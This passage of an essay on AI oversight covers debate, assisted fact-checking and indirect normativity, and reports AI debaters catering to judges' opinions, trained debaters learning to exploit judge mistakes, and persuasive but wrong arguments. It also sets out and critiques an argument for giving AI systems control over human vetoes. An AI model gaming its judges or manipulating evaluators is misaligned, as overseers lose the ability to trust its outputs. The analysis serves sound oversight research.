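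The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. A majority vote of people working without help was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, it scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people improved the overall result by

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

for a total of 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

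The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing them only search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. People who saw the AI rater's evidence did better than people without help when its verdict was correct, and no worse when it was wrong. Showing people the verdict with the AI's reasoning or confidence made them follow it too often when it was wrong. Opposing arguments did not help either, perhaps because there was so much to read.

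People brought overall accuracy to 91.3% when they were given quotations and their answers were combined by majority vote. Some had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of this result. By a later round, people had become much better at checking facts without help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced it. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore make the same people less accurate after a few weeks.

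For the low-jealousy society, these results suggest showing evaluators evidence about marriage and grief without the AI's verdict. The results don't show which questions developers should leave to people. The AI rater's confidence was useful because the researchers could compare it with correct answers. Getting the same answer from an AI system 50 times, such as that two weeks is too short to mourn, would show only that the system is consistent.

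Jain and colleagues argue that people will, by definition, always be more accurate than AI about their own preferences. But people can misreport what they value when they are rushed or misled, as the framing experiments suggest, so they may still need help to express their preferences even if they are the ultimate source of information about them.

### The missing answer key

The experiments described above can show whether assistance improves factual judgments because the researchers knew the answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also tests debate on problems with checkable answers. It cites a study of oversight in four games. In that study, debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

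The UK AI Security Institute makes the same assumption when it asks researchers to find out whether training should give more weight to confident raters, whether raters improve with discussion or extra time, and when they ignore an assistant or follow it uncritically. For these questions, it assumes that the quality of an AI system's output has a ground truth, for example because its consequences are clearly good or bad. That seems reasonable for judging a program that crashes, but less reasonable for judging a society whose widows mourn for two weeks.

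Carro and colleagues know of only one debate experiment on questions without known answers, their own earlier study *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). It used 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and both the debaters and the judge were AI models.

Before each debate, the researchers tested which side each AI debater favored. They then described a judge with the opposite outlook and let the debater choose a side. Debaters tended to choose the side that matched the judge's outlook. When the debaters argued both sides, they were more persuasive on the side they had originally favored, but another AI model rated their arguments for the other side as better. These results suggest that in a debate about values, AI debaters may cater to the evaluator's opinion instead of finding weaknesses in it, though they don't show which side was right.

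*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) extends the Google DeepMind approach to tasks related to AI safety. But neither the factual experiments nor the experiment on moral dilemmas had people judge, with AI assistance, how good an unfamiliar outcome would be.

Researchers could begin by adapting the dialysis test suggested earlier for films. Some healthy people would read a debate about daily life on dialysis, and others would read a plain description of the same length. If those who read the debate predicted patients' moods more accurately, the debate would have improved their judgment beyond what a description of the facts could do.

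Researchers could also test debate for framing effects. UK AISI wants to know whether small changes to the question change the result of an oversight method, and knows of no earlier work on this. Each judge could read either how many assaults a fall in jealousy would prevent or how many would remain, as in the experiment with eight versions. If judges' answers differ less between the two wordings after a debate than without one, debate has made the answers more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

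### Debate that tolerates mistakes

Debate becomes riskier when developers train AI systems to win it, because the systems can learn which mistakes judges make. This is called judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a form of debate that should still work if people make some mistakes. They assume that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may change people's answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any mistakes within that limit.

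Suppose people might be asked any of 100 equally likely questions and ε is 0.03, so Bob can replace three answers. Alice claims that marriages in the low-jealousy society would be happier than ours.

- **Two answers, both needed:** Bob replaces one of them, and Alice loses.
- **Five answers, any three of which are enough:** Bob replaces three. Two are left, and Alice loses.
- **Seven answers, any four of which are enough:** Bob replaces three. Four are left, and Alice wins.

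If people are wrong about at most three of the 100 questions, an observer can trust the third result without knowing which answers are wrong.

In practice, Bob could not write out his choice for every possible question. The researchers suggest saving a copy of him before the debate and asking the copy which answers he would replace. They would also test the copy on randomly chosen questions to make sure it did not replace too many answers.

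The drawback of this protection is that Bob knows what the debate is about, so he can use all his replacements on the answers that matter. If the claim that the low-jealousy society is better than ours depends on whether two weeks is long enough to mourn, Bob will replace that answer and win, even if people were right about it. Alice therefore needs several separate ways to support her claim. She may find them for a prediction about marriage, but disputes about value often depend on one judgment.

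The researchers also point out that the result depends on which questions count toward the error rate. If people are wrong about 100 of the 10,000 questions they might ordinarily face, perhaps because those 100 are about customs that no one alive has experienced, their error rate is only 1%. But trained debaters could steer every debate toward those 100 questions, and people would then be wrong every time they were consulted. Developers could instead measure errors only over the questions that come up in debates, which they can observe. They would then have to assume that people answer nearly all of these strange questions correctly.

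Readers of the proposal asked how to measure ε when the questions have no known answers. The reply was that developers can compare ordinary answers with those from larger teams with more time and expertise, which can sometimes be more accurate. That should work for a question about divorce rates. For a question about mourning, the comparison would show how often people change their minds after more thought, but not how often they were wrong.

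The other suggestion was to raise ε until the AI system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This finds the most protection possible while the system remains useful, but it doesn't show whether that is enough.

### When many judgments share a mistake

Developers may not be able to make up for weak individual judgments by collecting many of them, because the judgments can share the same error. Bowkis and colleagues explain how this could happen when AI systems carry out safety research. Ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe provide much less evidence than they seem to if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how such models behave. Even if each paper reports its own uncertainty correctly, someone who treats the ten as independent will be far too confident.

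The same reasoning applies to overseers who use an AI assistant. Suppose each of ten overseers would approve a bad plan 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten approve it is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. If they make mistakes only because their shared assistant leaves out an important fact, they will all approve the bad plan together 20% of the time. Even a small shared risk can matter more than everything else. If the assistant misleads all ten just 1% of the time, the chance that they all approve is at least 1%, about 100,000 times higher than the calculation for independent mistakes suggests.

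Bowkis and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more common with AI systems, because copies of a model share the same training. Reading fewer papers would reduce the problem, but researchers would then have to trust whoever chose those papers.

Experiments with AI judges provide some support. Carro and colleagues asked panels of copies of one model to discuss debates, after instructing some copies to start with a false belief about the topic. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. In the three-judge panels, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58% to 64%, in panels of seven that contained different models. Those models also played people of different ages and backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from mixing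 models.

Giving overseers different assistants would therefore be sensible, but it would not remove the mistakes that people share. Decomposition would not remove them either if the smaller questions depend on a common assumption. Someone who believes that people without jealousy must be indifferent to each other will probably predict short marriages, shallow friendships and lonely children. An assistant that treats these as three separate objections to the low-jealousy society is counting one guess three times. If Alice's seven answers all depend on the same guess, they could all be wrong at once.

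## Deferring the judgment to better-placed people

An evaluator who cannot judge the low-jealousy society well, even with an assistant, could leave the judgment to someone who will understand it better. That person might be the evaluator herself in thirty years, or someone who doesn't exist yet.

AI researchers call this approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function, which in slightly different words is

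U(w) = the rating I would give world w once I had reflected on it under ideal conditions

The formula doesn't specify those conditions. Full-information accounts assign the judgment to someone who knows everything relevant, but nobody can know that much. A more recent proposal assigns it to a long succession of fairly ordinary people.

### A chain of one-day judgments

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) suppose that researchers have solved ELK, so that AI systems honestly answer clear questions about the consequences of their actions. An evaluator could then ask whether she will get dinner tomorrow, or whether the woman on the camera is really her sister. She could not usefully ask how good the next thousand years will be, because the answer may depend on concepts nobody has yet. For example, people may not yet know how to think about whether an alien form of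 life matters morally.

Even this starting point may be unattainable. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that it is hard to design a system to be honest about things hidden from the person asking.

If researchers did have honest answers, the evaluator would judge only the next 24 hours and whom to trust after that:

1. The AI system considers many possible actions and predicts which people could exist after each one.
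2. The evaluator asks what happened to those people and picks the one whose decisions she most trusts. This will usually be herself tomorrow, but she can pick someone wiser.
3. The AI system predicts whom that person would pick, then whom the next person would pick, and so on for a long time.
4. It takes the action that it predicts the last person would like best.

If H₀ is the evaluator today, then

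Hₙ₊₁ = the possible person whom Hₙ most trusts to choose next

U(a) = how much the last person in the chain likes action a

Suppose scientists develop a drug that lowers jealousy. Ruth's AI system has to decide whether to promote the drug to everyone, oppose it, or help volunteers try it for a year.

| Who chooses | Possible delegates | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth on Monday | Ruth on Tuesday after a night's sleep, or after a night of arguing online | The rested Ruth |
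| Ruth on Tuesday | Ruth on Wednesday after reading about the drug, or after meeting three couples who took it in a trial | The Ruth who met the couples |
| Ruth on Wednesday | Ruth on Thursday, or her friend Miriam, who has counseled couples for twenty years | Miriam |

If the chain stops there and Miriam would rate the three actions 2, 4 and 7, the AI system helps the volunteers. It can do this on Monday because it predicts the later choices instead of waiting for them. Ruth never has to say whether the low-jealousy society is better than ours. A longer chain could reach people who grew up among the volunteers.

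Christiano and colleagues leave many details open. The future is uncertain, so Ruth would be choosing between probability distributions over people. Each delegate would also help decide what happens in the world, instead of leaving every decision to the last one. They offer the scheme to illustrate how answers to simple questions might be enough to guide a powerful AI system, and don't insist that anyone should build it.

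### Earlier proposals and gradual change

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI system should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had matured together for longer. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extend this reasoning to everyone and act where their improved wishes agreed. In judging agreement, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

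Christiano (2012) tried to specify such a goal precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, although he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. That version relied on hypothetical people who might reach strange conclusions because their circumstances were very unlike real life. The 2021 chain instead relies on people who live fairly normal days and who the AI system predicts could really exist.

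Karnofsky makes a related case without a formula. He thinks people are justified in resisting a very different world if they have not reached it through a series of smaller changes. Someone from 300 years ago might feel fine about modern life after living through each change in turn. He also imagines a gradual move to a calmer world like the low-jealousy society, in which many people become much calmer once it is easy, others complain that life is losing what made it interesting, and some decide not to join in.

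Those who decline would be useful to everyone else, because evaluators could compare them with people living at the same time who accepted. Evaluators could not do this if the whole population took each step together.

### What the chain depends on

Ruth has to find each step in the chain familiar enough to judge, and a step of one day usually is. This lets the chain reach people who have a concept that the first evaluator lacks, an advantage that films and discussions don't have. For example, no reader in the year 1300 could have understood a credit rating, but each generation could have understood the next one's money.

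Judging whom to trust is harder than judging whether somebody has eaten. Ruth may look well on Tuesday even if she has spent the evening with a clever manipulator. Christiano and colleagues accept that simple questions would not reveal this.

Trust also has to carry along the chain. Ruth trusts Miriam, but Miriam may trust a charismatic teacher whom Ruth would cross the street to avoid. Small errors can add up too. If each day's choice had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing an error that nobody later corrected, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be

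0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.03

Later delegates would presumably correct many mistakes, as people do now, so whether deferring to them works depends mainly on how often a mistake also damages their ability to notice it.

Picking a favorite adds a further risk, because an AI system that searches through a million possible Ruths for the one she would trust most may find one who only seems wise. Christiano and colleagues suggest that in such cases Ruth might prefer to delegate to a range of people.

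Meanwhile, the AI system would have to keep the people in the chain safe and gather resources for them to use once they had decided what they wanted. It could do this without much information about their eventual wishes, since people with almost any goal would want to be alive and have some influence. But it would have to be about as capable as any rival system that was not waiting for human advice.

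It would also have to guard against manipulation that nobody can recognize. Suppose the paperclip advertisement described earlier is one of 1,000 that Ruth might see, and she doesn't care which one she sees. In the other 999 futures she rejects a world full of paperclips, so the AI system could discount the one future in which she approves of it, without knowing how the advertisement works.

This rule fails if people need unusual conditions to think clearly. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, so most of the future Ruths would be mad and the sane one would be the outlier. They would therefore make an exception for conditions like those humans are adapted to. That works for air, but it is harder to apply to jealousy. People have always lived with jealousy, so the exception would favor keeping it, even if it has always distorted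 their judgment of love.

The last requirement is that nobody has to make an irreversible decision before the chain has produced an answer. If a rival is about to seize most of the world's resources, the AI system cannot wait for Ruth's grandchildren to finish thinking. A delegate might also realize that the system should have acted differently years earlier. The system could still change course, because it is only predicting what she would say. But if she knew that her answer might lead it to choose a different past, she might keep quiet, because she might never have been born in that past.

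### When every step looks acceptable

Suppose most people read a description of a society with much less jealousy and grief, and call it worse than their own. Both emotions average 50 on some scale, and a treatment can lower them by one point a year. Each January, people look back on the previous year and vote on whether to continue. They quarreled a little less, slept a little better and didn't miss the lost point, so they vote yes. After thirty years both averages are 20, widows mourn for two weeks, and people live in the society that most of them had called worse.

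Yudkowsky doubts that the first verdict should automatically take precedence. He asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, but their disgust would have been no reason to prevent it.

The last verdict is not necessarily better than the earlier ones. People at 20 may approve because they have learned that love survives without jealousy, or because they can no longer feel what they have lost. We can't tell which from the thirty votes, because the treatment had already changed the people who cast every vote after the first.

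Researchers could test this by running the chain backward. They would ask people at level 20 whether they would accept one more point of jealousy and grief, then predict their answer at 21, and so on. If people would accept every step back up to 50, the original votes show only that they don't mind small changes. If people at 20 would refuse the first step up, although people at 50 accepted the first step down, that is some evidence for the lower level, because attachment to the present alone would have led both groups to refuse.

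It also matters whether the people at the end could explain themselves to the people at the beginning. Yudkowsky calls a future wish short-distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, medium-distance if they would first need a lot of education and argument, and long-distance if they would find it incomprehensible. He would let very distant selves prevent things more easily than demand them. If those selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we cannot follow, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling our lives with them. Similarly, people at 20 could reasonably warn people at 50 against making jealousy permanent, but would need to explain much more before telling them to give it up.

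I would not want either verdict alone to decide the matter, but a reader might object that somebody has to decide. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the final outcome and could only approve it or switch the system off. But this would still leave one evaluator judging an unfamiliar outcome. The people at 50 had read only a short description, so their verdict seems enough to justify delaying the change and insisting that it be reversible, but not forbidding it forever. Karnofsky imagines a world where people can choose a different way of life and find themselves back in a waiting room ten years later, free to choose again. Volunteers who spent ten years at 20 and then returned to 50 could at least tell the others whether they wanted to go back to 20.

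### Whether human values survive new situations

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has a more basic objection. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Even an AI system that faithfully served its users could accidentally corrupt their values by giving them new powers faster than their moral ideas could adapt, or entertainments they could not resist. Searching for whatever people like most can also easily end up selecting whatever fools them. If Ruth asked for the best argument about grief, the system might find one that was irresistibly persuasive but wrong.

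Dai also expects deliberate manipulation to be easier than defending against it. An attacker can check whether the target has adopted the intended view, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information. Cutting Ruth off from everyone would protect her, but she would stop learning. People can catch some bad reactions by reasoning slowly about them, though cults have overcome that safeguard without help from AI.

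Christiano and colleagues answer a similar worry about their chain by pointing out that people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and can only hope that a long series of such choices leads somewhere good. They compare this to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing water along. They admit that the chain may not end well, but think the question is basically the same without AI.

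That reply works if daily life stays roughly as it is, but Dai points out that it might not. Until now, Ruth's possible tomorrows have come from ordinary life, and no machine has searched through millions of them for the one she would like best. Christiano and colleagues recommend changing people's surroundings slowly, if necessary through agreements between AI systems, but whether people could go slowly without losing out would depend on what everyone else was doing.

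### Handing the judgment to AI systems

Ruth can defer to Miriam by treating her opinion as evidence, which she can ignore if the reasons are poor, or by letting it settle the question. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2021 essay on idealized values that there are many ways to idealize a person, which may lead to different values, so the person still has to choose among them. Ruth would therefore have to decide whom to count as improved before she could let an improved self settle everything else.

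The chain already allows a delegate to choose a machine. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, provided that the systems reconsider their values in response to moral arguments. Such systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. People also tend to ignore moral conclusions they find inconvenient. Bentham's Bulldog compares letting them overrule a wiser AI system to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

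Bentham's Bulldog sets demanding conditions for deferring to the systems. Researchers would need strong evidence that the systems were not scheming. The systems would need stable values that they would still revise for good reasons, and they would first have to make good decisions where less was at stake, such as when running a company. Philosophers could help judge whether the systems were better at philosophy than the best humans.

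These tests are much better at checking predictions than values. Carlsen's wins show that he is better at chess, but there is no such record for judgments about how long a widow should mourn. A company's results would not show whether its AI manager was right about grief, and philosophers can assess only arguments they can follow. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests requiring systems from several companies to agree, which would make it harder for one company to impose its values but would not remove mistakes the systems share.

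Critics worry that handing decisions to AI systems would disenfranchise people. Bentham's Bulldog replies that conscious digital minds may one day vastly outnumber humans, so excluding them could disenfranchise far more beings. Humans might also keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide what happens in distant space. Critics also fear that the AI systems would end up with alien values. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will drift anyway unless someone locks them in, which would be worse. But drift alone doesn't justify handing over control. In a chain of delegates, values can change without anyone locking them in, and a person chooses who decides next at every step.

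Bentham's Bulldog would also like an early handover to be reversible, with a legal process for people to take back control. That is a sensible precaution in case the AI systems turn out to be wrong. But Bentham's Bulldog expects that the moral errors AI systems could correct are the ones people least want to correct, so people might also take back control when the systems were right.
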